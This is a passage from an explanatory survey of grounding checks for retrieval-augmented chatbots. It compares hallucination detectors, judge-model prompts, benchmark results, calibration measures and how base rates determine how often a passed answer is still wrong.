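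Whether splitting helps depends on the checker. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* compares checks on whole and split summaries across four test sets, using the language model Llama 3.3 to do the splitting. It measures balanced accuracy, the average of a check's success rates on supported answers and on ungrounded ones. Splitting raised the balanced accuracy of a 355-million-parameter MiniCheck from 62.5% to 68.8%, but lowered that of the seven-billion-parameter version from 73.5% to 71.2%. GPT-4o also did better on whole summaries, though with different prompts. Larger models may be able to work through an answer's claims without help, in which case splitting mainly adds errors.

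### Marking unsupported words

Some detectors identify which words in an answer are unsupported. *LettuceDetect* (2025) introduced a model that takes the context, question and answer together and labels each token of the answer as supported or unsupported. Neighbouring unsupported tokens form a marked passage. The training data came from RAGTruth, a collection of model-written answers in which people had highlighted the unsupported words.

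In the insurance answer, such a detector would probably mark "£12,000". An answer with any marked words usually counts as ungrounded, so a single wrong figure isn't averaged out by the rest of the answer.

In 2026, Kovács and colleagues extended the method to computer code, the output of programming tools, and documents with tables and headings. Their best model, which has two billion parameters, now writes a list of the unsupported passages instead of labeling tokens. It gives each passage a category, such as "contradiction", and software then finds the passages in the answer.

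To train it, the researchers started from correct answers and had another language model propose small replacements, such as a plausible but nonexistent function name in place of a real one. Software then made each replacement, so they knew exactly which characters were wrong. They discarded edits that changed too much of the answer or introduced a name that was already in the context. About half of the attempted edits to code passed these tests.

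On answers about code, the new model had an F1 score of 0.60 for marking the right characters, compared with 0.17 for the original LettuceDetect. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed errors and needless marks. The new model still had trouble when one field name or condition was wrong in a large block of otherwise correct code, or when a single version number or count was miscopied in a fluent answer.

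This approach has particular difficulty with missing words. "It covers physiotherapy" is wrong because of what it leaves out. A detector could mark the whole sentence, but one trained on Kovács and colleagues' data learns to mark the smallest passage that an edit has changed, and a pure deletion leaves no such passage. The insurance answer would still fail because of the £12,000. But someone who corrected only the marked figure would keep the physiotherapy error, and might assume the detector had confirmed that the rest was correct.

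Even when an error is plain, people disagree about where it begins and ends. One annotator might mark "12,000", another "up to £12,000 a year" and another the whole sentence. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) combined 6,461 examples from six collections of human-marked text and found that unclear boundaries and unreliable labels made detectors hard to evaluate. Detectors trained on one kind of text also did worse on others. LettuceDetect's F1 was 0.83 on document-based questions from RAGTruth, the collection used to train it, and 0.20 on biographies.

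### Judge models

A judge model is a general-purpose language model that receives the context, the answer and written instructions for assessing the answer. The same model can apply a strict or a lenient standard, depending on the prompt.

The prompts for FACTS Grounding, a Google benchmark of how faithfully models answer from long documents, show how much the wording matters. In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested seven prompt designs on 402 answers that people had labelled. One short prompt asks the judge to think step by step and call the whole response accurate or inaccurate. A more demanding prompt asks the judge to label each sentence as supported, unsupported, contradictory or not in need of support. It requires an explanation for each label and an excerpt from the context for every supported or contradictory sentence, and it rules out world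 knowledge "unless it is truly trivial".

With GPT-4o as the judge, replacing the short prompt with the demanding one cut the false acceptance rate from 94% to 32% but raised the false rejection rate from 1% to 17%. Requiring an excerpt might help because, to call the physiotherapy sentence in the insurance answer supported, the judge has to quote the passage about physiotherapy, which contains the missing condition.

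A judge estimates whether someone following the instructions would accept the answer. If it returns only a label, its uncertainty about borderline cases is lost. It may also pass a true statement that the context doesn't contain, because instructions can't remove its own knowledge. Judges make the opposite mistake too. Kovács and colleagues found that large general-purpose models often marked correct new code as fabricated. In a small test, one model treated gaps in a shortened context as evidence of fabrication.

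Judges also rate their own answers higher than those of other models, by 3.23% on average in Jacovi and colleagues' tests. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Grounding* (2024), the announcement of the benchmark, gives this bias as the reason for using three judges from different companies: Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each judge's score for a model is the share of the model's answers that the judge accepts as grounded, and the benchmark averages the three scores.

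Averaging the judges' scores reduces the effect of self-preference, but the result depends heavily on which judges the organizers chose. On the public questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted 86.7% of GPT-4o's answers, while GPT-4o itself accepted 71.7%. That 15-point gap is far larger than the average effect of self-preference.

In the second version, described in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), Google uses Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 as judges, with a slightly modified prompt, and still averages their scores. The new prompt alone made GPT-5 much stricter. On 320 labelled answers, its false acceptance rate fell from about 72% to 32%, and its false rejection rate rose from 7% to 27%.

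An operator who uses several judges to filter individual answers needs a rule for combining their verdicts. Suppose that two judges overlook the errors in the insurance answer and accept it, while another rejects it:

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Average of the verdicts (accept = 1, reject = 0) | 0.67 |
| Majority vote | Pass |
| All judges must accept | Fail |
| Average weighted by reliability (0.6, 0.6 and 0.9 for the judge that rejects) | 0.57 |

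FACTS Grounding also used a unanimity rule, but one that made the check more lenient. Before counting an answer as accurate, it tested whether the answer addressed the user's request. The first version disqualified an answer for failing this test only if all three judges agreed.

Reliability weights can vary from one answer to the next. In *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), Li, Wang and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo trained a separate predictor for each of ten judges. Each predictor uses features such as a text's length, readability and topic to predict whether its judge's score will be close to a human expert's. For each answer, the system selects the judges with the highest predicted reliability and gives the most reliable ones the most weight. Agreement with human experts was highest with about five to eight judges and fell slightly with more.

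A majority vote of several judge models can be less accurate than a single model. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* proposes a method called FaithJudge, which gives the judge other summaries of the same article, with their errors annotated by humans. On FaithBench, a majority vote of three FaithJudge models had a balanced accuracy of 80.7%, while OpenAI's o3-mini alone reached 84.0%. Adding o3-mini to the vote did not help. FaithJudge needs human-annotated summaries of each article, so it suits leaderboards better than live chatbots.

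As with human annotators, voting works best when judges make unrelated mistakes. If each of three judges has a 20% chance of overlooking the missing referral, and their mistakes are independent, a majority will overlook it about 10% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, a majority will still overlook it 20% of the time.

### Estimates without derivations

All six methods estimate support, either with a model learned from examples or with a rule of thumb such as a 0.65 similarity threshold. Running the classifier again on the insurance answer gives the same entailment score, 0.62. This confirms the calculation but doesn't show that any claim in the answer follows from the policy. The score also can't be read as a 62% chance that the answer is supported unless someone has tested the scores against human labels.

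Some checks offer partial evidence. Google's check cites passages, and the demanding FACTS prompt requires the judge model to quote them. A simple program can confirm that a quoted excerpt appears in the context, but whether the excerpt supports the sentence is still the judge's opinion. The judge's written explanation is also generated by a language model and can be wrong.

A derivation would list the premises taken from the documents and every step from them to the claim, so a person or a simple program could check each step without trusting the model that wrote it. To produce a derivation, a system must first translate the documents and the answer into formal logic, and that translation can introduce errors.

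## How often the checks are wrong

A grounding score is an estimate, so the only way to find out how often a check is wrong is to run it on answers that people have labelled. The error rates vary widely. One detector, built on the small model Mistral-7B, misjudged 0.4% of the answers in one test and 27% in another, although it had trained on examples from both. Much of this variation comes from the test sets, so a published accuracy means little unless the reader knows where the wrong answers came from, who labelled them and which model did the checking.

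### Precision, recall and F1

Most of these studies report F1, which combines precision and recall. Recall is the share of ungrounded answers that the check flags, so a recall of 0.8 means a false acceptance rate of 20%. Precision is the share of flagged answers that really are ungrounded. F1 is low if either of them is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose that 35 of 100 answers are ungrounded, and a check flags 50 answers, 28 of which are ungrounded. Its recall is 28/35, or 0.80, its precision is 28/50, or 0.56, and its F1 is 0.66.

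A check with no skill can get a respectable F1. If 35 of 100 answers were ungrounded and a check flagged all 100, its recall would be 1 and its precision 0.35, for an F1 of 0.52. If 50 were ungrounded, its F1 would be 0.67. F1 scores are therefore comparable only between checks run on the same answers, and even then two checks with similar scores can make very different mistakes.

### Natural errors and errors written to order

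For TRIVIA+, Chen and colleagues took questions and passages from five existing collections and had three models answer them: Gemma 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and a large commercial model from 2024 that they don't name for legal reasons. They kept the questions on which the commercial model's answer had few words in common with the reference answer, because such answers are more likely to be wrong. They didn't prompt the models to make mistakes. About 35% of the 3,224 answers were ungrounded.

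HaluEval, an older and much larger test set, gets its wrong answers from GPT-3.5, which was instructed to make them wrong.

Chen and colleagues ran the same two kinds of checker on both sets and on the question-answering part of RAGTruth, whose errors are also natural. One checker was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a carefully written judge prompt. The other was Mistral-7B, tuned on labelled examples from the set it was checking. The error rates below are calculated from their published precision, recall and accuracy.

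| Test set | Checker | F1 | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **HaluEval** (written to order) | Tuned Mistral-7B | 0.996 | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.825 | 13% | 24% |
| **RAGTruth** (natural) | Tuned Mistral-7B | 0.671 | 30% | 9% |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.617 | 14% | 21% |
| **TRIVIA+** (natural) | Tuned Mistral-7B | 0.663 | 23% | 30% |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.694 | 18% | 29% |

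On natural errors, no checker in the study reached an F1 of 0.7. On TRIVIA+, the better of these two checkers passed nearly one in five ungrounded answers and flagged more than a quarter of the grounded ones. Some of this measured error comes from unreliable labels, since the annotators also found these long documents hard.

The RAGTruth rows show why F1 is a poor guide for choosing a filter. The tuned model has a higher F1 than the judge because it rarely flags good answers, but it passes twice as many ungrounded ones, which a hospital might consider a bad trade.

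When Chen and colleagues expanded the judge's prompt to include three examples it had got wrong, its false acceptance rate on TRIVIA+ fell from 18% to 15%, but its false rejection rate rose from 29% to 32%, and F1 hardly changed. They also tried SelfCheckGPT, which has a model answer the same question several times and treats disagreement between the answers as a sign of error. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it wrongly flagged about 73% of the supported answers on RAGTruth.

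### Test sets that flatter the checks

A model prompted to write a false answer tends to write it in a recognisable way. When Chen and colleagues plotted answers by the similarity of their embeddings, HaluEval's false answers were separate from its true ones, while the natural errors in RAGTruth and TRIVIA+ were mixed in with the sound answers. A tuned detector can therefore do well on HaluEval by learning what errors written on request look like, without comparing the answer with the context.

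Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, tested how well wording alone separates wrong answers from right ones. They computed a simple word-overlap score from the answers' text and measured its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5. The word-overlap score reached 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on a set of legal questions and 0.71 on a medical set.

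They then tested their own detector, which reads a language model's internal activity. On HaluEval, it scored 0.96 with the original answers but 0.62 when the model wrote its answers freely. Such detectors are not grounding checks, because they don't compare answers with documents. The result still counts against HaluEval as a test of any method, since a method can score above 0.95 there for reasons that don't apply in ordinary use.

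Labels can flatter a check as well. Human labelling is expensive, so some researchers have a language model do it. Chen and colleagues tried this on TRIVIA+, where the model's labels matched the human ones for only 74.9% of the answers, and scored their checkers against both sets of labels:

| Checker | F1 against human labels | F1 against model-made labels |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three examples in the prompt | 0.69 | 0.93 |
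| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, automatically improved prompt | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Tuned Mistral-7B | 0.66 | 0.71 |

The first two checkers used extended versions of the prompt that had produced the labels, so they probably repeated most of the labelling model's mistakes. The test counted each repeated mistake as a success. A buyer who saw only the right-hand column would think the first checker was nearly ready for use.

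Wrong labels can lower a check's score as well as raise it. When Chen and colleagues flipped 15% of the human labels at random, the plain judge's F1 fell from 0.69 to 0.61, because many of the flipped labels belonged to easy answers that it had judged correctly. Wrong labels inflate a check's score when they are wrong on the same answers as the check.

Researchers still use models to label answers. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets, with GPT-4o-mini labelling the answers. GPT-4o-mini had access to reference answers, which makes labelling easier than judging an answer from passages alone, but any errors it made would still favour detectors that resemble it.

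### Long contexts

Many earlier test sets have short contexts. HaluEval's average 344 characters, a few sentences, compared with 9,300 in TRIVIA+. Chen and colleagues therefore broke down their TRIVIA+ results by length:

| Checker | Under 1,000 characters | 1,000 to 5,000 | Over 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Same, three examples in the prompt | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
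| Same, automatically improved prompt | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Tuned Mistral-7B | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

Every checker did worse on the longest contexts. If errors are about as common there as in the rest of TRIVIA+, the scores in the last two rows are no better than the 0.52 that flagging every answer would get. The automatically improved prompt made almost no difference on contexts up to 5,000 characters but clearly worsened results on longer ones, so an operator who tuned a prompt on short examples could make the check worse without noticing.

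Five thousand characters is about 800 words, and Amazon Bedrock's check accepts contexts twenty times as long. A policy document, a contract or a patient's file would normally fall into the last column. Some methods can't run on such material. ReDeEP, which uses a model's internal attention patterns, failed to process 14% to 22% of the TRIVIA+ answers because their contexts were too long.

### Material unlike the training data

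A company that buys a detector will use it on its own documents, which the detector has never seen. SHAM-Bench, a collection of human-marked text that Huang and Lane put together from six sources, gives some idea of what to expect. They tested six tuned detectors and prompted three general-purpose models (GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-4B and Olmo 3 7B) to list unsupported passages. The table gives F1 for finding sentences with errors. Of the three general-purpose models, it includes only the strongest, GPT-5-mini with reasoning switched on. Scores are comparable only within a column, because errors are much more common in some tasks than in others.

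| Detector | Questions about documents | Text from structured data | Biographies | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, tuned on RAGTruth | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| LettuceDetect, tuned on RAGTruth | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.34 | 0.63 |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| AlignScore | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5-mini, prompted | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.76 |

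The first two columns contain only RAGTruth data, so the first two detectors were tested there on data like that used to train them. On biographies and translations, they did worse than GPT-5-mini, which had no special training. GPT-5-mini averaged 0.69 over all six tasks, against 0.64 for the best tuned detector, and its scores varied less from task to task than those of any tuned detector.

AlignScore scored low on structured data, probably because it was never trained on this kind of context, a computer-readable record with labelled fields instead of prose. It missed more than half of the faulty sentences, and about three quarters of the sentences it flagged were sound.

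Tuning also fits a detector to the error rate in its training data. Huang and Lane tested a detector trained on PsiloQA, where 96% of the examples contain an error. It flagged nearly everything, including answers from sets where errors are rare. The Llama detector was trained on RAGTruth summaries with few errors, and it flagged too little in summaries that had many. A detector can therefore flag too much or too little for a new customer, even if the documents resemble those it was trained on.

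GPT-5-mini still missed 2,524 of the 10,066 passages that human annotators had marked. Huang and Lane counted a passage as missed only if the model had marked no part of it. They gave the missed passages to a newer model, GPT-5.4, which attributed 64% of the misses to faulty human labels. Most of the other missed passages departed only slightly from the source, for example by being too general or adding a detail.

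GPT-5-mini missed about 11% of the genuine errors if GPT-5.4's verdicts were right, and 25% if the annotators' were. Nobody checked GPT-5.4's verdicts by hand, and the two models come from the same company, so they may make the same mistakes.

### Computer code and the output of programming tools

Code is an extreme change of domain for a detector that learned from news and encyclopedia articles. Kovács and colleagues built a test set of 2,015 answers from real software bugs and their fixes. About half of the answers had small errors that the language model Gemma 4 31B had proposed. Four existing detectors judged whole answers:

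| Detector | False acceptance | False rejection (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 14% | 87% |
| Lynx-8B | 27% | 68% |
| Granite Guardian 4.1 8B | 10% | 81% |
| MiniCheck-7B | 0% | 100% |

HHEM flagged 86% of the faulty answers and about 87% of the sound ones, so its verdict did not help tell them apart. The low false acceptance rates in this table would be misleading without the second column.

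Much larger general-purpose models weren't much better. Nemotron-3-Ultra, which has 550 billion parameters, had an F1 of 0.70 for deciding which answers contained an error, even with a prompt written for code. Flagging every answer would have scored 0.67. Much of the problem was that the model often marked correct new code as fabricated.

A model that is useful for checking one kind of material can be nearly useless for another. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had an F1 of 0.66 for marking which characters were wrong in answers about Wikipedia pages, 0.33 for answers about the output of programming tools, such as test reports, and 0.18 for code. The small model that Kovács and colleagues trained for the task scored 0.82, 0.72 and 0.60.

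That model probably benefited from having trained on inserted errors like those in the test. HaluEval shows how much a detector can gain from knowing the style of artificial errors. Kovács and colleagues reduced the risk of an inflated score by testing on code repositories that were absent from the training data, keeping the edits small and reviewing every code example in the test set. They still caution that their benchmark doesn't measure how often such errors occur in practice.

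### Summaries on which detectors disagree

FaithBench focuses on articles whose summaries popular detectors disagreed about. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* uses only the summaries that annotators found either consistent or clearly wrong, leaving out those labeled questionable or benign. This should make the task easier, but seven small detectors, including versions of HHEM, AlignScore and MiniCheck, had balanced accuracies between 50% and 56% on whole summaries, where guessing would give 50%.

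GPT-4o scored 66% with a prompt from FACTS Grounding, and o3-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in early 2025, scored 69%. HHEM's current open version improved its score from 53% to 67% when it judged each summary's claims one at a time.

Disagreements among some of these detectors, including HHEM, decided which articles went into FaithBench, so their errors are overrepresented there. MiniCheck played no part in the selection, but its seven-billion-parameter version still had a balanced accuracy of 56% on FaithBench, compared with 79% to 80% on three other sets of summaries. A customer's documents probably contain both easy and hard cases, so both results are relevant, and the lower one applies to the answers that most need checking.

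FaithJudge raised o3-mini to 84% using human annotations. FaithBench has ten summaries of each article. When o3-mini judged one, FaithJudge also gave it the other nine, with the passages that human annotators had marked as unsupported, the label for each passage and the relevant parts of the source. The model caught more errors when it had more annotated summaries.

When given human notes on all nine other summaries of the same article, o3-mini passed 74 of the 396 bad summaries, a false acceptance rate of 19%. It flagged 27 of the 203 good ones, a false rejection rate of 13%.

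A live chatbot's check normally has no such notes, so the unaided 69% is the better guide to how it would perform on material this difficult. If a company's chatbot always answers from the same few documents, its staff could annotate past answers and show the annotated answers to the judge. The company would still have to test whether notes on answers to other questions help as much as notes on summaries of the same article.

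### Drug questions and vendors' comparisons

PlaceboBench is closer to high-stakes use. It starts from 69 questions that healthcare professionals sent to drug information centres. Seven language models answered each one using the European Medicines Agency's official documents, and people marked the unsupported passages in the 483 answers.

Blue Guardrails, a company that sells a hallucination detector, built the test and used it to compare its own product with six others. Blue Guardrails' *Hallucination Detection Comparison* reports that the six rivals judged between 53.6% and 62.3% of the answers correctly:

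| Tool | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Blue Guardrails | 94.4% |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 62.3% |
| RAGAS, with GPT-5.2 as judge | 62.0% |
| Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and MiniCheck | Between 53.6% and 62.3% |
| Vectara's HHEM | 53.6% |

The company points out that a tool that flagged every answer would be right about 45% of the time. If 45% of the answers are ungrounded, a tool that passed every answer would be right about 55% of the time, which is slightly better than HHEM.

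Part of the reason may be how Blue Guardrails set the thresholds. For the tools that return a score, it chose the threshold with the highest F1 and then reported accuracy. Flagging every answer in this set would give an F1 of 0.62, so choosing by F1 tends to favour thresholds that flag many answers, which can lower accuracy. A different threshold might have made the same tools look better. The comparison also gives no false acceptance or false rejection rates, which a hospital would need.

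Microsoft's check couldn't handle contexts above 55,000 characters, so Blue Guardrails tested it on only 294 of the 483 answers. To check the other 189 with it, a hospital would have had to shorten the documents.

The 94.4% figure needs independent confirmation because the company that sells the winning tool also built the test. The tool may therefore use the same definition of "unsupported" as the test's labels. Competing tools designed for a more lenient standard would lose points whenever they accepted an inference the labels counted as unsupported.

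Another vendor's comparison, Guardrails AI's *AI Guardrails Index*, has a different winner. The company's own detector and MiniCheck perform best, while the Google and Microsoft checks lag in accuracy. Those two checks are also weak in the other comparison, but there MiniCheck is within a few points of guessing. A buyer can't infer from either comparison how a tool will do on other documents.

### Whether newer judges do better

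Many of these checkers are old by the standards of the field. AlignScore dates from 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024. General-purpose models have since improved at almost everything, very likely including comparing an answer with a document.

RAGTruth reports that GPT-4, used as a judge, had an F1 of 0.63 for finding faulty answers, compared with 0.79 for a fine-tuned Llama 2. On TRIVIA+, however, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better than a fine-tuned model.

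Reasoning before answering also helps. In Huang and Lane's tests, it raised the F1 score for marking which words were wrong from 0.43 to 0.50 for GPT-5-mini and from 0.30 to 0.44 for the small model Qwen3-4B. Without reasoning, Qwen3-4B often marked errors in texts that had none.

The highest figure for a recent judge is an F1 of 0.93, from a narrow test in *MonperrusBench* (Monperrus, 2026). Monperrus asked models about his own life and identified their mistakes himself, then had frontier models, the most capable of the time, look for those mistakes. One person's biography is a much simpler reference than a set of drug regulations, so this figure is closer to an upper limit than to a typical result.

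Recent judges still make many mistakes on harder material. The 62% for RAGAS on the drug questions came from using GPT-5.2 as the judge, although the way RAGAS averages over claims may have made the result worse. With Google's second FACTS prompt, GPT-5 accepted about a third of the ungrounded answers as grounded. GPT-5-mini beat every tuned detector that Huang and Lane ran on FaithBench, but its F1 for finding faulty sentences was only 0.49.

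A larger model isn't necessarily a better judge. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave four open models from 2026 the same 300 claims, each with a packet of passages. Each packet mixed the evidence that professional fact-checkers had recorded with passages about other claims. The models had to call each claim supported or refuted, or answer that the evidence was conflicting or insufficient. The last column treats each model as a grounding check that passes only the claims it calls supported.

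| Judge | Correct verdicts, of 300 | Supported claims it recognised, of 105 | False rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 186 | 72 | 31% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 156 | 44 | 58% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 157 | 44 | 58% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 99 | 19 | 82% |

The smallest judge did best because the others gave a verdict of not enough information much more often. Qwen 27B gave that verdict on 151 claims, compared with 93 for the 9B version. The 27B model's other verdicts were right 81% of the time, against 75% for the 9B model's, so it might be the safer filter but would block many more good answers. All four judges ran in compressed form with reasoning switched off, which probably lowered their scores.

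Pavlíček and colleagues also asked Qwen 9B about each claim five times, changing only the order of the passages. All five verdicts agreed for 200 of the 300 claims. For the other 100, the verdict changed at least once with the order. An operator who runs the check once per answer would not see these changes.

Better judges may also have to find subtler errors, because the answers they check come from better models. Pavlíček and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which fifteen models checked each other's solutions to mathematical, knowledge and reasoning problems. The stronger models' mistakes were much harder to detect. Many of the answers in these test sets are older than the judges. RAGTruth's come from models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and part of SHAM-Bench predates ChatGPT. A high score on these sets would therefore show only that a current judge can catch the kinds of errors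 models made around 2023.

None of these studies tested the leading commercial models of late 2026 as judges, so their figures don't show how well the best available check would do now. An operator who wants to rely on such a model would have to test it on recent, human-labeled answers from their own chatbot.

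## Why a pass is only a probability

Tests like these measure the share of bad answers that a check passes and the share of good answers that it flags. But someone reading a passed answer needs to know how likely that answer is to be ungrounded. This depends on the check's error rates, how common bad answers were before the check, how many claims the answer makes, and whether software rewrote the answer to pass the check.

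### Three meanings of "probabilistic"

A grounding check can be probabilistic in three ways. It may return a score between 0 and 1, which looks like a probability. Its verdict on the same answer may change from one run to the next. And it gives the wrong verdict on some answers. An entailment classifier normally gives an answer the same score on every run, but some of its scores are wrong. A judge model that returns only "supported" or "unsupported" gives no score, but its verdicts can still vary between runs and be wrong.

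A judge model's verdicts can vary between runs because a language model normally picks each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At zero the model should always pick its most likely word, but verdicts still change. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the share of verdicts that flipped between runs from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times each at temperature zero on Google's cloud platform. Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped 0.13% of its verdicts on one benchmark, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 flipped between 5% and 10%. Gemini 2.5 Pro flipped about 5% overall, but about 40% on the items where its verdict ever changed. The likely cause is that cloud computers process many users' requests together, which introduces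 tiny rounding differences that change close verdicts, though Ayyagari didn't test this. These judges were rating and comparing chatbot answers, not checking them against documents, so a grounding check's flip rates could be higher or lower.

When a check is used as a filter, borderline answers matter because the software may resubmit them after they fail. If a bad answer has a 40% chance of passing on each run and the software submits it up to three times, it will get through 78% of the time. A consistent check is not necessarily a good one, since it could pass the same wrong answer every time.

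### What a score of 0.9 means

A judge's scores are calibrated if they match how often the answers are supported. For example, nine in ten of the answers scored 0.9 should be supported. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, stress that a judge calibrated on one kind of material may not be calibrated on another.

The way most checks compute their scores doesn't ensure that the scores are calibrated. Google's score, for example, is roughly the share of an answer's claims that the check finds supported, so a score of 0.9 on an answer with ten claims means that one claim failed. If the check is right about that claim, the chance that the whole answer is supported is zero, not 90%.

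To test calibration, an operator takes answers that people have labelled, groups them by score, and compares each group's average score with the share of its answers that are supported. Suppose that 1,000 answers give these results:

| Score | Answers | Average score | Share supported | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1 | 600 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 300 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Below 0.7 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

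The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes expected calibration error (ECE) as the most common summary in deep learning. It is the average gap, usually with each group weighted by its size:

ECE = 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.095

This check is overconfident at its highest scores, where an operator would rely on it most. Going by those scores, 5% of the answers that receive them should be ungrounded, but 15% are.

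A useless check can have a perfect ECE. If 65% of all answers are supported and a check gives every answer 0.65, its ECE is zero, but its scores don't separate supported answers from unsupported ones. Afrin and Shihab therefore rely mainly on two other measures. The Brier score is the average of (score − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a supported answer and 0 for an unsupported one. The useless check gets 0.23, and a perfect check gets 0. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. An unsupported answer adds 0.9 if the check scored it 0.6, and 4.6 if the check scored it 0.99.

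Scores like those from grounding checks have proved overconfident in tests. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) tested a score that, like Google's, is the share of checked claims that pass. On 484 items, of which 81% were correct, its ECE was 0.111. Platt scaling, which uses labelled examples to fit a curve that converts old scores into new ones, cut this to 0.060. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) applied ECE and four other measures to 14 judge models and also found overconfidence. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out that calibration tests need only a score and a right-or-wrong label for each example, which most benchmarks already have, but that researchers outside the specialty seldom run them.

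Recalibration corrects the scores without improving the check. Afrin and Shihab show that a conversion curve that always rises leaves the ranking of the answers unchanged. If a bad answer outscored a good one before, it still does, so no threshold on the new scores will pass the good answer and reject the bad one.

The correction may also fail on new material. Afrin and Shihab fitted curves on one task, such as arithmetic or summarizing, and applied them to another. Platt scaling did harm in 34% of cases, while a simpler curve fitted to 16 labelled examples from the new task did harm in 9%. Their judges were estimating whether small models' answers were correct, not whether documents supported them, and each task had only 40 items. But Afrin and Shihab prove that no method can guarantee calibration on new material without labels from that material, and this applies to grounding scores too.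 An insurer that buys a check calibrated on news summaries would need to label some answers about its own policies.

Even a calibrated score is an average over a group of answers, and the chance that a particular answer is supported can be different. Suppose a fifth of the answers scored 0.9 are about long documents, and 70% of these are supported, compared with 95% of the rest. The average is 90%, so the score is calibrated, but an answer about a long contract has a 30% chance of being unsupported, three times what the score implies.

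### Residual error and the base rate

Many operators use only the verdict, pass or fail. What they need then is the residual error, the share of passed answers that are ungrounded. Bayes' rule gives it from three numbers:

residual error = b × m / (b × m + (1 − b) × (1 − f))

Here b is the base rate of ungrounded answers, m is the false acceptance rate and f is the false rejection rate. The top of the fraction is the share of all answers that are ungrounded and pass. The bottom is the share of all answers that pass.

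For the plain Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge that Chen and colleagues tested on TRIVIA+, m is 0.18 and f is 0.29. If those rates held everywhere, 10,000 answers would give the following results:

| Base rate | Ungrounded answers that pass | Supported answers that pass | Residual error | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 36 of 200 | 6,958 of 9,800 | 0.5% | 5% |
| 10% | 180 of 1,000 | 6,390 of 9,000 | 2.7% | 24% |
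| 35% | 630 of 3,500 | 4,615 of 6,500 | 12% | 60% |

The check is equally good in every row, but a pass is wrong about once in 194 times when the base rate is 2% and about once in eight when it is 35%, as it is in TRIVIA+.

The check's effect is easier to see in terms of odds, meaning the number of ungrounded answers divided by the number of supported ones. A pass from this judge multiplies the odds by m/(1 − f), which is 0.18/0.71, or about 0.25, whatever the odds were before. To reach a residual error of 0.1% with this judge, an operator would need a chatbot whose base rate was already about 0.4%.

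At a 2% base rate, the residual error is low mainly because 98% of the chatbot's answers would be sound without the check. The check blocks 2,842 good answers to stop 164 bad ones, so if staff review the flags, about 95% will be false alarms.

The operator has to find the base rate by having people label a random sample of answers, because the share of answers the check flags is not a reliable estimate of it. At a base rate of 2%, this judge flags 30% of all answers. An operator who knew the error rates could correct for the false flags, but a small mistake in those rates would change the result a lot. If the false rejection rate were really 28%, the same number of flags would imply a base rate of nearly 4%.

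The error rates and the base rate can also change together. When a company replaces its chatbot's model with a stronger one, the base rate should fall, but the remaining mistakes may be harder to catch, as in the fifteen-model experiment mentioned earlier. *Variation in Verification* (2025), which reports that experiment, suggests this is because weaker models more often make surface-level errors, such as contradicting themselves, which are easy to spot. Suppose the new model cuts the base rate from 10% to 2%, but the check now misses half of the bad answers instead of 18%. The residual error falls from 2.7% to 1.4%, while an operator who reused the old miss rate would expect 0.5%.

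### Many claims in one answer

Some checks and tests count errors per claim, which can make a long answer look safer than it is. Suppose an answer makes 20 claims, and each has a 1% chance of containing an error that the check missed. If the errors are independent, the chance that none of the claims contains one is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so about 18% of such answers contain at least one missed error. For answers with 100 claims, the share rises to about 63%.

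Errors in real answers may not be independent. If the chatbot misreads a table, every figure it takes from that table may be wrong. When errors cluster like this, the same number of errors falls in fewer answers. In the extreme case, one answer in a hundred gets all 20 claims wrong and the rest have no errors, so only 1% of answers contain an error. However the errors are related, the share of answers with an error can't exceed 20 × 1%, or 20%.

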